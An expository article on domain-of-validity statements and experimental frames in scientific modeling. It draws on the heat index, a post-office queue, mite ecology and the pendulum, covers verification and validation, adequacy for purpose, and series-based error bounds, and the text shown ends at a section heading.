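# Validity Frames and Domain-of-Validity Statements in Scientific Modeling and Simulation

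## What a domain-of-validity statement says

A scientific or engineering model is a set of equations, rules or computer code that people use in place of a real system to answer questions about it. Engineers use models to predict how a car's suspension will respond to a pothole, or how a nuclear reactor would behave in an accident. Every model leaves something out, so it can be trusted only for certain questions, under certain conditions and to a certain accuracy. A domain-of-validity statement makes those limits explicit.

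Modelers need such declarations because models seldom fail visibly. A computer evaluates an equation for whatever numbers a user enters, and a wrong answer has the same format as a right one. For example, US forecasters calculate the heat index, which expresses how hot a given mix of temperature and humidity feels, with a version of a polynomial from Rothfusz (1990), *The Heat Index "Equation"*. Rothfusz fitted the polynomial to a table of values that R. G. Steadman had published in 1979. For a cool day of 50°F and 50% relative humidity, it gives a heat index of 99°F. The National Weather Service's documentation page *The Heat Index Equation* limits the polynomial to heat index values of about 80°F and above and supplies a simpler formula for cooler weather, which gives 47°F for the same day. A person outdoors would notice the mistake, but a program that only passes the number along has no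 way to detect it.

Errors at the hot end of the range are harder to spot because everyone expects a high value there. Steadman's table has no entries for the hottest and most humid combinations, and the agency warns that the polynomial is not valid beyond his data, but forecasters have used it there anyway. Romps and Lu (2022), in *Chronically underestimated*, extended Steadman's model to all temperatures and humidities and used it to recompute the heat index for past US heat waves. For the worst heat wave, in July 2011, the polynomial gives a peak of 139°F and the extended model gives 157°F.

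### The domain of validity as a set

The quantity of interest is the output of the model that the user needs to be right. The tolerance is the largest error in that output that the user will accept. The domain of validity is then the set of conditions under which the error stays within the tolerance. For a quantity of interest $q$ and a tolerance $\tau$,

$$D(q,\tau)=\{\,x\in X : d\big(M_q(x),\,S_q(x)\big)\le \tau\,\}$$

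$x$ is one complete description of the conditions, $X$ is the set of all conditions that can physically occur, $M_q(x)$ is the model's output, $S_q(x)$ is the real system's output, and $d$ measures the distance between the two outputs.

For single numbers, $d$ is the size of the difference. In many systems, however, results vary between runs, so repeated experiments and repeated simulations each yield a distribution. To compare these distributions, Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, use the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, $\int |F(y)-G_n(y)|\,dy$, where $F$ comes from the simulation and $G_n$ from $n$ measurements. The area has the same units as the quantity of interest, so a user can compare it directly with the tolerance.

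None of these ingredients is new. Sargent's tutorial on simulation models uses a 1979 definition of validation by Schlesinger and colleagues, which ties satisfactory accuracy to a domain of applicability and an intended application. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) makes the tolerance explicit and bases it on the model's intended use.

Because the definition includes both $q$ and $\tau$, a model has a separate domain of validity for each question and each user's tolerance. For example, the schoolbook model of a falling ball ignores the air, and its error can be measured against the standard equation, in which air resistance grows with the square of the speed. For a ball with a terminal speed of 40 metres per second, the airless model gives the duration of the fall to within 5% for drops of up to about 50 metres. It gives the speed at impact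 to within 5% only up to about 16 metres, because over short drops the air changes the speed by about three times as large a percentage as the time. With a tolerance of 1%, the limits shrink to about 10 metres for the duration and 3 metres for the speed.

The question can also concern a decision. Biglari and Denil (2025), in *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)*, compare two traffic simulations that could inform a car's lane changes. In the detailed one, every surrounding vehicle has its own controller. The simpler one needs less computation and assumes constant acceleration. They count the simpler model as valid wherever both simulations lead to the same choice between changing lanes and staying put, even if the predicted trajectories differ. Comparing trajectories would rule out conditions in which the difference has no practical effect. However, they test the simpler model only against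 the detailed simulation, so any error the two share with respect to real traffic goes undetected. The heat index has the same weakness. Rothfusz reports an error of ±1.3°F relative to Steadman's table, which itself came from a model of the human body.

A domain-of-validity statement is a claim about the set $D$, which exists whether or not anyone knows it. Users forgo some good predictions if the declared set is smaller than $D$, and accept some bad ones if it is larger. Good average accuracy does not show whether the declared set is too small or too large. *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) proposes separate tests for subregions of the input space, because a model can be adequate overall and fail locally.

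### The parts of a statement

Besides the input ranges, a user needs to know which output they apply to, how accurate that output is, and what the accuracy claim is based on. The heat index documentation gives most of this information, but it is spread across several places.

| Part | What it settles | The heat index polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | The output that the statement covers | Apparent temperature in °F |
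| Ranges of inputs and surroundings | The conditions under which the claim holds | Temperature and humidity within Steadman's data; wind of 5 knots; a person of 147 pounds walking at 3.1 mph in long trousers and short sleeves |
| Tolerance | The largest acceptable error | None stated; Rothfusz gives only the error of the fit, ±1.3°F |
| Evidence | How anyone knows | Regression on Steadman's table |
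| Model version | The exact equations or code that the evidence concerns | The 1990 polynomial; the current version adds corrections for very dry and very humid air |
| Action outside the range | What the user should do instead | A simpler formula below about 80°F; no alternative for extreme heat |

Modelers most easily forget the surroundings. Wind is not an input to the polynomial, so a still day and a windy day at the same temperature and humidity have the same heat index, although wind affects how the body loses heat. Wind is therefore an influencing factor, a property that the model does not control but that affects its accuracy. Rothfusz reminds forecasters that the index assumes a fixed wind speed of 5 knots and suggests that they could use this fact when writing public statements about heat stress.

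The model version matters because a comparison with measurements is evidence about the code that produced the results. If the equations later change, the old comparison may no longer support the model, even if the change improves it.

Software can enforce the action specified for use outside the range. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2008) responded to a call for, among other things, user interfaces that block out-of-bounds parameters. The current revision, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), turned several recommendations into requirements, including guidance on use and a record of the data and software behind a model. The accompanying handbook, which NASA (2026) approved in February, has a new appendix on use statements.

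Together, these parts form a conditional guarantee. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, write it as a contract, a device from software engineering that here pairs an assumption about the operating conditions with a guarantee of validity that applies only while the assumption holds. Outside those conditions the model may still be valid, but the contract does not guarantee it. One contract can replace another if its assumptions are no stronger and its guarantee is no weaker. Braun and colleagues want to use such rules to assemble simulations for testing automated vehicles, where there are too many test cases for experts to judge each setup by hand.

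### Verification and validation

A simulation can be wrong because the computer solves the equations badly or because the equations describe the world badly. Verification checks for the first problem and validation for the second. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003), a report for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, describes how each works.

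Verification compares the program's output with a solution known to be accurate, ideally an exact one worked out by hand for a simplified problem. It checks for errors caused by dividing space and time into finite steps, stopping an iterative calculation too early, rounding, and programming mistakes. It does not test whether the equations describe reality. Validation compares the program's output with experiments. Verification should come first because a numerical error and a physical error can cancel, so an unverified code may match the experiment and then be badly wrong in the next case.

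Oberkampf and colleagues hold that nobody can demonstrate a nontrivial model's accuracy for all possible conditions, so the two checks can assess only the specific cases tested. They describe validation results as "historical statements", which record that a model once reached a given accuracy on given problems.

Modelers disagree about whether validation includes judging a model accurate enough for its use. Oberkampf and colleagues define validation as measuring the disagreement between model and experiment, and they treat adequacy as a separate decision. They report that the US defense community includes adequacy in validation. Under the narrower definition, an engineer can truthfully call a model "validated" after finding it off by 40%. A domain-of-validity statement that lists the measured error and the tolerance separately means the same thing under both definitions.

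Statistical significance is a poor substitute for a tolerance. The National Research Council points out that if the measurements are very uncertain, a test for zero discrepancy will fail to reject even an extremely biased model. If the measurements are plentiful, the test will reject a model whose error is too small to matter. The council's committee prefers to estimate the discrepancy, with error bands, and compare it with a specified tolerance.

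### Tested conditions and intended conditions

The domain of validity is the set of conditions under which a model is in fact accurate enough. It differs from the validation domain, which is Roy and Oberkampf's term for the set of specific conditions, such as a given temperature, load and part shape, at which someone has compared the model with experiment. It also differs from the application domain, which is the set of conditions under which someone wants to use the model, such as the operating envelope of an aircraft.

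Oberkampf and colleagues distinguish three cases by how much the tested conditions overlap with the intended ones. In the easiest case, the tests cover the whole application domain, which they considered the most common situation in engineering design. Partial overlap occurs when a design is new in some respect; their examples include the crash response of new car structures and the entry of a probe into another planet's atmosphere. In the hardest case, there is no overlap because nobody can run experiments under closely related conditions. They place many high-consequence systems in this category, with examples such as the safety of nuclear reactors during failures and the performance of nuclear waste repositories. In their view, tuning a model's parameters until it fits the available data is not a convincing starting point for predictions when there is no overlap.

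A model's intended use can differ from its validation in the quantity predicted as well as in the conditions. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) illustrates this with an ice-sheet model. Modelers calibrate it on the surface velocity of the Humboldt Glacier in a steady state, validate it on the last decade's change in the grounding line (where the ice lifts off the bed and begins to float), and then use it to forecast the glacier's mass in 2100, a quantity they have not measured. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014), Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues argue that agreement with observations by itself shows only that the model can predict the observed quantities under the observed conditions. Justifying the 2100 forecast requires a further argument about how the glacier's future mass is connected to the observed quantities and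 where the model's errors enter.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Suppose an engineer has checked a model at room temperature, 400°F and 800°F, and wants an answer at 600°F. Using the model between tested points is called interpolation. In *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), an interview published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, Oberkampf explains that the engineer runs the model afresh at 600°F rather than averaging the neighbouring results. The engineer uses the neighbouring results only to estimate the error. That estimate can vary from point to point because the model's assumptions hold better under some conditions than others. For instance, a beam formula for small deflections loses accuracy as the deflection grows. Oberkampf suggests fitting a surface to the errors at the tested points and reading off a margin for the point in between.

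When a model has several inputs, it is hard to judge whether a new case lies between those already examined. Statements often give a separate range for each input, and together those ranges form a box that can contain combinations no one has examined. According to *Extending the Heat Index* (Lu and Romps, 2022), Steadman's heat index at 80% humidity is defined only for air between 59°F and 88°F, while in drier air it extends to much higher temperatures. At 95°F and 65% humidity it is undefined, although his model handles 95°F in drier air and 65% humidity in cooler air.

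The problem grows quickly with the number of inputs. If a model is tested at a central condition and then at a low and a high value of each input in turn, with the others held at the centre, the smallest convex region containing the tests fills $1/n!$ of the box defined by the ranges of the $n$ inputs. That is half the box for two inputs, 1/120 for five, and less than one three-millionth for ten. A table of ten ranges can therefore describe a region that is almost entirely extrapolation, even though each range was tested.

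It is also difficult to choose the right axes for the domain. The National Research Council describes a model of falling balls with air resistance, tested on a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball dropped from heights of up to 60 metres. The user wants to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres, which is an extrapolation in height. In radius and density, the softball lies inside the triangle formed by the other three balls, so a liberal statement would include it at 40 metres, while a conservative one would include only the three balls tested. The softball also differs in surface smoothness, which affects air resistance but is not one of the axes.

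Extrapolation, the use of a model outside its validation domain, is often unavoidable. Oberkampf says in the interview that engineers make large extrapolations far more often than they think. To quantify the risk, he and Roy propose fitting a regression to the model's errors at the tested points and extending it to the new conditions. They set the uncertainty due to the model's form at $\max(\hat d,0)+P$, where $\hat d$ is the extrapolated error and $P$ is the half-width of its prediction interval. This is better than ignoring the error, but it assumes that the error will follow the same trend under the new conditions. The National Research Council describes how that assumption can fail. A physical process that hardly affects the tests, and that the model therefore omits with little loss of accuracy, may dominate under the new conditions. A regression on the old errors cannot reveal it. The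 council found no agreed mathematical framework for judging such predictions, and relied on subject-matter experts to judge which changes in conditions are likely to leave a model valid.

The same limit applies to formal proofs about artificial intelligence. Under proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, a verifier would prove that an AI system's effects stay acceptable according to a mathematical model of the world. Such a proof applies to the real world only where the model is valid.

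Fields differ in the evidence they use to locate the boundary of a model's validity. In the theory of modeling and simulation, an experimental frame specifies the conditions under which someone observes a system or experiments with its model. Physicists derive limits from the terms that an approximation drops, and engineers who fit formulas to data take theirs from the range of the measurements. Nuclear engineers compare calculations with benchmark experiments, or combine scaled-down tests with expert rankings of what matters. Machine-learned substitutes for computationally demanding simulations rely largely on statistical evidence, and models that run alongside a working machine rely on continuous monitoring. Accident investigators reconstruct cases in which a model was used beyond its limits. Formal proof can establish what follows from a model, but evidence that the model fits the world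 has to come from the other methods.

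## Experimental frames in the theory of modeling and simulation

A domain-of-validity statement pairs an output with the conditions under which someone needs it. Bernard Zeigler called such a pairing an experimental frame in his 1976 book *Theory of Modeling and Simulation*. He treated several styles of modeling as ways of describing one general mathematical system, which takes in inputs over time, changes state and produces outputs. In *Introduction to Systems Modeling Concepts*, the opening chapter of the second edition, Zeigler, Praehofer and Kim (2000) recall that differential equations had a long mathematical history by 1976, while simulations that jump from one event to the next existed mostly as code in particular simulation languages. The general description covered both, so a modeler could write down a frame before choosing a style of model.

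In a 1979 chapter on an ecosystem, Zeigler ranked frames by how much data they require. His 1984 book on multifaceted modeling addressed how to organize many models in a library. A third edition of the original book was published in 2018.

### System, frame, model and simulator

*Introduction to Iterative System Computational Foundations and DEVS* (Zeigler, 2019) summarizes the current framework, which has four parts. The source system is the real or virtual thing under study, treated as a source of data. The experimental frame sets the conditions for observing or experimenting with it. The model is a set of instructions for generating data, and the simulator, usually a computer, carries them out.

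Correctness relates the simulator to the model. A simulator is correct if it generates the output that follows from the model's instructions, starting state and inputs. Validity relates the model, the system and the frame, so the claim "this model is valid" is incomplete without a named frame. The frame also matters for the simulator, because a numerical approximation can be acceptable in one frame and cause unacceptable error in another, as Zeigler notes in *Components of a Theory of Modeling and Simulation*, an appendix to a National Academies report.

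In its simplest form, a frame is a choice of variables. Zeigler gives the example of a forest, where one could measure almost anything. Someone studying how lightning starts fires might choose lightning, rain, wind and smoke, and a more refined frame would add the moisture of the vegetation and the amount of unburned material. But variables alone do not fully define an experiment. Oren (1981), in *Concepts and Criteria to Assess Acceptability of Simulation Studies*, also requires a frame to specify the schedule of inputs, the starting and stopping conditions, and how to collect and condense the data.

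Zeigler recommends writing the frame before building the model. In *Areas of Research in Modeling and Simulation*, another appendix to the same report, he blames part of the cost of US defense simulations on projects whose level of detail was chosen without a frame.

### A frame as a working device

A frame can also be equipment or software attached to the system. Its generator supplies the inputs, its acceptor monitors whether the required conditions hold, and its transducer turns the raw outputs into the measures the user wants.

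Take a post office counter with one clerk, whose manager wants to know how long the average customer spends there, from arriving to leaving. For a simulation of the counter, the generator could produce 12 customers an hour at random moments, each needing four minutes of service. The acceptor checks that one clerk is on duty throughout, that no more than 15 customers arrive in any hour, and that the counter is empty at the beginning and end of the run. If a second clerk opens a window, the acceptor rejects the run, because it no longer bears on the manager's question. The transducer notes each customer's arrival time $a_i$ and departure time $d_i$ and computes the average visit for $n$ customers:

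$$\bar T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-a_i)$$

The same frame applies to the real counter, but the experimenter cannot control when customers arrive there. Actual arrivals therefore supply the input that the generator would otherwise produce, and the acceptor has to select the periods in which the frame's conditions happened to hold.

Most parts of a domain-of-validity statement have a counterpart in an experimental frame. The generator and acceptor define the ranges of inputs and surroundings, and the transducer defines the quantity of interest. The tolerance applies when someone compares the model's results with the system's. A frame contains no evidence that any model passed that comparison.

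### When one frame contains another

Zeigler (2026), in *Experimental Frame–System Under Test (EFSUT)*, defines two relations for organizing many frames and models. Under the first, a frame $E'$ is derivable from a frame $E$, written $E'\le E$, if one can get $E'$ from $E$ by selecting some of the variables, restricting the admissible inputs and outputs, or coarsening the measurements. In his worked example he also allows aggregation, such as adding up counts. Informally, anyone who has the data for $E$ can work out the data for $E'$ without going back to the system.

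The other relation, applicability, holds between a frame and a model when the frame's inputs, outputs and conditions have a meaning in that model. A simulation that tracks only the number of people at the counter has no variable for an individual's visit, so a frame about individual visits is not applicable to it. Applicability is weaker than validity because a model can produce an answer of the right type that is still wrong.

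A short example from the post office shows how the relations work. Customers A, B and C arrive at minutes 0, 1 and 2, and each needs four minutes of service. The real clerk calls whoever has waited longest, but a programming error makes the model's clerk call the newest arrival.

| Frame | Data it records | Real counter | Newest-first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | Who arrives and leaves, and when | A leaves at 4, B at 8, C at 12 | A leaves at 4, C at 8, B at 12 |
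| Visit lengths | Minutes spent by each customer | A 4, B 7, C 10 | A 4, B 11, C 6 |
| Head count | Number of people present at each moment | Rises to 3 at minute 2; falls at 4, 8 and 12 | The same |
| Average visit | One number | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |

All of the lower frames are derivable from the full log. The average visit is derivable from the visit lengths, and also from the head count $N(t)$, because each person present adds one minute to the total for every minute of stay:

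$$\bar T=\frac{1}{n}\int N(t)\,dt=\frac{21}{3}=7$$

The head count and the visit lengths, though, cannot be derived from each other, because a head count does not identify who left and a list of durations does not include arrival times. The order is therefore only partial, since some pairs of frames cannot be ranked.

A model that agrees exactly with the system in the full log must agree with it in the other three frames, since their data are functions of the log. Agreement in one of those frames does not guarantee agreement in the log. For example, the newest-first model is right about the head count and the average but wrong about individual visits by up to four minutes. Evidence gathered in a more detailed frame therefore also applies to the frames derivable from it, but a match on averages does not test predictions about individual visits.

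When validity means agreement within a tolerance rather than exact agreement, a derived frame does not automatically inherit the same tolerance, so the modeler has to recalculate it. If every visit length is right to within a minute, the mean is too, but the total for 100 customers can be off by 100 minutes. Coarsening can also turn a small error into a wrong answer. If the longest visit lasted 9.8 minutes and the model gives 10.4, the error is less than a minute, but the model's output would wrongly show that the counter missed a ten-minute target.

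Zeigler's example comes from experiments by the ecologist Huffaker, who placed oranges among a larger array of rubber balls and populated them with two species of mite. One species fed on the oranges and the other ate the first, and both had to cross the balls to find food. The most demanding frame records the food, prey and predators in every cell. Less demanding frames record only the totals, or only whether each cell is empty, holds prey or holds predators. The least demanding records only how many cells are in each of those states. Zeigler matches these frames with four models, ranging from a detailed one that combines differential equations with events to one that tracks only the number of cells in each state.

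He pairs the detailed model only with the most detailed frames. That seems to conflict with his 2019 account, in which the more detailed of two models is valid in more frames. It also seems to conflict with the ordering itself, since anyone can add up cell-by-cell output to get totals. A condition in the 2026 paper may resolve the conflict. A model accommodates a frame only if the frame provides all the information the model needs. The detailed mite model needs starting numbers for every cell, and a user who has only totals cannot supply them. Whether a detailed model can serve a less demanding frame depends on its inputs as well as its outputs.

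Zeigler also sketches how to turn these pairings into tests. One test runs the model of totals from the same starting conditions as the detailed model and flags any difference beyond a tolerance. Passing it shows that the simplification preserved the detailed model's behavior, including its mistakes. The other test, the only one of the two that uses observations of mites, runs the model of cell states from Huffaker's layouts and compares the time to extinction and the share of occupied cells with his records. Zeigler leaves formally checking whether a frame applies to a model to future research, so for now the pairing depends on the modeler's judgment.

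### Replicative, predictive and structural validity

The framework defines three grades of validity, each requiring a closer match between model and system than the one before. A model has replicative validity in a frame if its behavior matches the system's within an acceptable tolerance for every experiment possible in that frame. It has predictive validity if it can also forecast behavior not yet observed, which requires the user to set the model to a state corresponding to the system's current one. It has structural validity if it also reproduces, step by step and component by component, how the system gets from one state to the next.

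Prediction needs more information than replication does. At minute 3, three people are at the counter. Someone who knows only the head count cannot tell whether the next departure is a few seconds or almost four minutes away. A model can forecast that departure only if its state includes the remaining service time and the user can measure that time.

The newest-first model has both replicative and predictive validity for the head count. It lacks structural validity, but this doesn't affect the head count until conditions change. If customers start to walk out after six and a half minutes in line, everyone at the real counter stays, because the waits before service are 0, 3 and 6 minutes. In the model, B waits 7 minutes and leaves, so the head counts no longer agree. Getting the mechanism right is therefore one reason to trust a model in a frame where nobody has tested it. Detail alone is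 not such a reason. Zeigler warns that a very detailed model can be badly wrong because some of its components work differently from the real ones.

Between two models, as opposed to a model and the world, a mathematician can sometimes prove that nothing relevant has gone missing. The tool is a homomorphism, a mapping $h$ from the states of the detailed model to the states of the simpler one that preserves transitions and outputs:

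$$h(\delta(s,x))=\delta'(h(s),x),\qquad \lambda(s)=\lambda'(h(s))$$

Here $s$ is a state of the detailed model and $x$ an input. The functions $\delta$ and $\lambda$ give the detailed model's next state and its output in the frame, and $\delta'$ and $\lambda'$ do the same for the simpler model. The left-hand equation means that simplifying first and then simulating gives the same state as simulating first and then simplifying.

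For the post office, let $s$ be the list of people present together with the service time remaining, and let $h$ replace the list with its length. When someone arrives, the list and the count both grow by one. When anyone leaves, the count falls by one and the next service takes four minutes. Both equations hold, so the simpler model gives exactly the same head count as the detailed model. If parcels instead take ten minutes and letters two, the time of the next departure depends on who is at the window. The count does not record this, so the mapping fails.

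Such a proof is possible because the modeler wrote both models and can inspect every state. The same technique can prove that a simulator executes a class of models correctly. Modelers are not given the states and transition rules of a real post office, let alone an aquifer, so they must use observation to assess how the model relates to the system.

### The objection from open systems

The definition of replicative validity covers every experiment possible in the frame, but tests cover only a few of them. The theory establishes that validity is relative to a frame and gives rules for carrying a result from one frame to another, but only evidence can show the boundary of the frames in which a particular model is valid.

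Critics doubted that such evidence could be obtained for some systems. Oren quotes the simulation researcher Elzas, who classified systems by how often they can be tested. An industrial process is repeatable, so experimenters can test it at will. Weather recurs, so observers can collect many cases over time. The world's climate has a single history, and Elzas held that a model of such a unique system could not be validated.

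Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made the best-known case for this kind of doubt in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They were writing about models that US agencies were using to judge whether a site such as Yucca Mountain in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste. They start from the premise that natural systems are open. A groundwater model needs the porosity and conductivity of the rock throughout the region, but hydrologists measure these at scattered points, usually on a much smaller scale than the blocks of rock in the model. Modelers fill the gaps with assumptions, so if a prediction fails, they often cannot tell whether the theory or one of the assumptions was wrong.

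A match between a model's output and the data is no easier to interpret than a mismatch, because different models can produce the same output and errors in two assumptions can cancel. Concluding from a match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since a false model can also match the data. Oreskes and colleagues also distrust the common procedure of tuning a model on half the data and "verifying" it on the other half, because modelers usually have to retune it at the second stage.

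Oreskes and colleagues support their logical argument with a record of failed forecasts. Hydrologists had compared earlier groundwater predictions with what later happened. In a review of five such studies, no model had predicted accurately, either because the modelers had misunderstood the system or because conditions changed in ways they had not anticipated. Five cases are few, but they show that a model can fit past data well and still forecast badly. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can only partially confirm a model, and that its main value is as a guide to further study. They also hold modelers responsible for stating the limits of the match between model and world whenever public safety is at stake.

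### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, agrees that talk of validated models breeds overconfidence, and thinks talk of confirmed models does too. Modelers usually know that a model is false, because they put in the idealizations themselves, so gathering evidence for its truth is pointless. They can instead test the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. In her main definition, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. For example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center might want to know whether a storm surge will exceed set danger levels at certain places in the next 48 hours. Their model is adequate if, used in their usual way and in usual circumstances, it very probably lets them answer this correctly.

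Parker's notion is broader than validity in a frame. It requires a model to suit its target, user, method, circumstances and purpose jointly. A very accurate set of equations may explain nothing to a user who cannot follow them. A forecasting model may fail with one method because one of its idealizations amplifies the errors that the method leaves in the starting data, but succeed with a better method.

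In the post office example, head counts cannot show whether the clerk serves the customer who has waited longest or the one who arrived last. This is a problem for someone seeking the true mechanism, but a manager who needs only head counts can use either model. The choice matters once customers start leaving the queue unserved, because the two models then give different results. Judging validity relative to a purpose therefore answers the argument from rival models within the tested frame, but not for extrapolation beyond it. It also does not answer the objection to the groundwater models, because their purpose was to forecast.

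Parker acknowledges that evidence of a model's adequacy for a given use can be hard to get. A direct test examines instances of that use, as when engineers check a model's forecasts of the output of a set of wind turbines. Directly testing a model of how radioactive material would spread from a reactor breach would mean waiting for a breach. Scientists can instead test the model on other materials released elsewhere, but if the test sites are flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results give only weak support. Parker also discusses a model for ranking water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. Its evaluators compared parts of it with past observations and asked experts whether its responses to changes such as altered dikes looked plausible. They then judged it adequate without explaining why these checks were sufficient together.

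The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that there may be no clear answer to whether a model is adequate for long-term climate prediction. He would instead assess whether its results are real possibilities. Parker replies that showing what could happen is itself a purpose, and an easier one to meet. Settling for this purpose is reasonable when knowing what could happen is useful, as in planning for floods, but it would not help a regulator who has to decide whether a waste site will stay within its legal limit.

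Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated this kind of move. In a note on a proposal to validate models only for a stated range and performance criterion, they observe that a modeler can always relax the criterion until the model passes, and ask, "Who decides what is plausible and what is acceptable?" Neither Zeigler's theory nor any measurement can settle that question. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, accept that scientific assessment may have to include goals beyond the pursuit of knowledge. On that view, a tolerance is partly a decision about which errors people are willing to live with, and stating it in a domain-of-validity statement at least lets others dispute it.

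Climate scientists already evaluate models by purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes an example from CMIP6, the sixth round of an international comparison of climate models. Scientists gave some of the CMIP6 models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

Evaluating something against a purpose is harder when its producers do not know who will use it. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that in microbiome research, the separation between those who generate processed data and those who use it can make adequacy for purpose a poor evaluative tool. Engineers who reuse simulation models face a similar gap, which is one reason to store each model with a validity frame, a record of where the model is valid and how someone established that.

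## Limits derived from the physics of an approximation

A homomorphism proves that a simpler model loses nothing in a given frame. Most simplifications do lose something, but a modeler who has the fuller theory behind the model can calculate how much, and then find the edge of the domain of validity before anyone runs an experiment.

The modeler starts by writing down the better theory, then looks for a small parameter, a dimensionless number $\varepsilon$ that shrinks to zero as the simple model becomes exact. The next step is to expand the quantity of interest in powers of that number:

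$$q=q_0\,(1+a_1\varepsilon+a_2\varepsilon^2+\dots)$$

The simple model keeps only the $q_0$ term of the series. If the modeler can prove that the dropped terms sum to at most $B(\varepsilon)$, the model stays within a relative tolerance $\tau$ wherever $B(\varepsilon)\le\tau$. Many people estimate the error from the first dropped term alone, which is quick but doesn't bound the sum of the rest.

### The pendulum

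Take a weight on a light, rigid rod of length $l$, swinging without friction under gravity $g$. Its angle $\theta$ from the vertical obeys

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}+\frac{g}{l}\sin\theta=0$$

For small angles, $\sin\theta$ is nearly equal to $\theta$. Replacing $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ gives an equation with a simple solution, whose period $T_0=2\pi\sqrt{l/g}$ is the same for wide and narrow swings. But $\sin\theta$ is slightly less than $\theta$, so the real restoring force is weaker than in the approximation and the real period is longer.

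To find out how much longer, one can use conservation of energy to get the speed at each angle and then add up the time the weight takes to pass through all of them. For an amplitude $\alpha$, the largest angle from the vertical, the exact period is

$$T=4\sqrt{\frac{l}{g}}\int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{d\varphi}{\sqrt{1-k^2\sin^2\varphi}},\qquad k=\sin\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

No finite combination of elementary functions equals this integral, as Villarino (2012), in *The AGM Simple Pendulum*, recounts. Expanding it in powers of $k$, integrating term by term and converting to powers of $\alpha$, in radians, gives

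$$\frac{T}{T_0}=1+\frac{\alpha^2}{16}+\frac{11\,\alpha^4}{3072}+\dots$$

The small parameter is $\alpha^2$. With a tolerance of 1%, setting $\alpha^2/16=0.01$ gives an amplitude of 0.4 radians, or about 23°.

Gatland (2007), in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*, shows how to turn such an estimate into a guarantee. In powers of $\sin^2(\alpha/2)$, the coefficients of the series are all positive and each is smaller than the one before, starting with 1/4 for the first correction. Keeping only that correction therefore gives too short a period. Replacing every later coefficient with 1/4 gives a geometric series, which is too long:

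$$\tfrac14\sin^2\frac{\alpha}{2}\;\le\;\frac{T}{T_0}-1\;\le\;\tfrac14\tan^2\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

The small-angle formula is thus certain to meet the 1% tolerance up to 22.6° and certain to miss it beyond 23.1°.

| Amplitude | First dropped term, $\alpha^2/16$ | Exact excess over $T_0$ | Guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.43% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| 30° | 1.71% | 1.74% | 1.79% |
| 45° | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
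| 60° | 6.9% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| 90° | 15.4% | 18.0% | 25.0% |

At 90° the first dropped term underestimates the error, and the bound is loose. Gatland's bounds with three correction terms are much closer together, at 17.2% and 18.5%. Lima and Arun's *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum* gives the error at 90° as 15.3%, because it divides the difference between the true and small-angle periods by the true period instead of the small-angle one.

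Other published limits for the pendulum vary widely. A laboratory manual, *Hitchhiker's Guide to First Year Physics Labs at UCD* (2010), recommends staying below 10° as a rule. The coefficients in its series should be squared but are not, so it puts the 1% limit at 16° and the error at 90° at nearly 50%. Villarino puts the 1% limit at about 14°, although the upper bound printed just above it guarantees an error within 1% up to nearly 20°. Both mistakes happen to make the limit stricter than necessary. A derived limit is reliable only if the algebra behind it is correct, and Villarino complains that almost nobody who publishes a pendulum approximation offers a rigorous error analysis.

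The limit also depends on the question. At 45° the period is off by only 4%, but the error accumulates with every swing. *Finding the period of a simple pendulum* (2018) notes that after about 13 oscillations the approximate pendulum is half a period out of step with the exact one. Predicting the weight's position after 100 swings to within a tenth of a period requires knowing the period to within 0.1%, which limits the amplitude to about 7°. Even 7° is too wide for a clock. Villarino repeats an example from Thurston, whose grandfather clock swings through 5° to each side. If Thurston set the pendulum's length with the small-angle formula, the clock would lose between 4 and 8 minutes a week.

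### Effects missing from the better theory

Rod length and gravitational strength cancel out of the ratio $T/T_0$, so the 23° limit also applies to a pendulum on the Moon or one a hundred metres long, even if nobody has timed either. A range fitted to measurements is justified only for the conditions covered by the data.

However, as with the two traffic simulations, comparing the small-angle formula with the better theory does not reveal any error that the two share. Millersville University's *Experiment of The Month* describes a student who timed a brass ball swinging on a thread in air and then under water. The period was about 10% longer under water, mainly because of buoyancy and the inertia of the water the ball pushed aside. The series also leaves out both effects, so at an amplitude of 2° it puts the error of the small-angle formula below 0.01%, even under water.

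Smaller omissions matter when the tolerance is tight. Brown University's *Pendulum Equations* gives the example of a 3-metre wire that stretches by about 1.6 millimetres. If the experimenter measured the wire before it stretched, the period will be about 0.03% longer than expected, which is as large as the effect of a 4° amplitude. Lima and Arun found that nylon cord stretched considerably in wide swings, so they used cotton thread instead, and they used a heavy lead cylinder to reduce air resistance. Their measurements were closer to the exact curve than two earlier sets, which deviated from it above 35° because of air damping. Nelson and Olsson (1986), in *Pendulum*, had to work through a list of such corrections to measure gravity to four significant figures.

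The expansion in $\alpha$ does not include the effects that belong on the list, so the experimenter has to know what they are. The same would be true if someone built an AI system's world model as an abstraction of physical law.

### Gases and the Knudsen number

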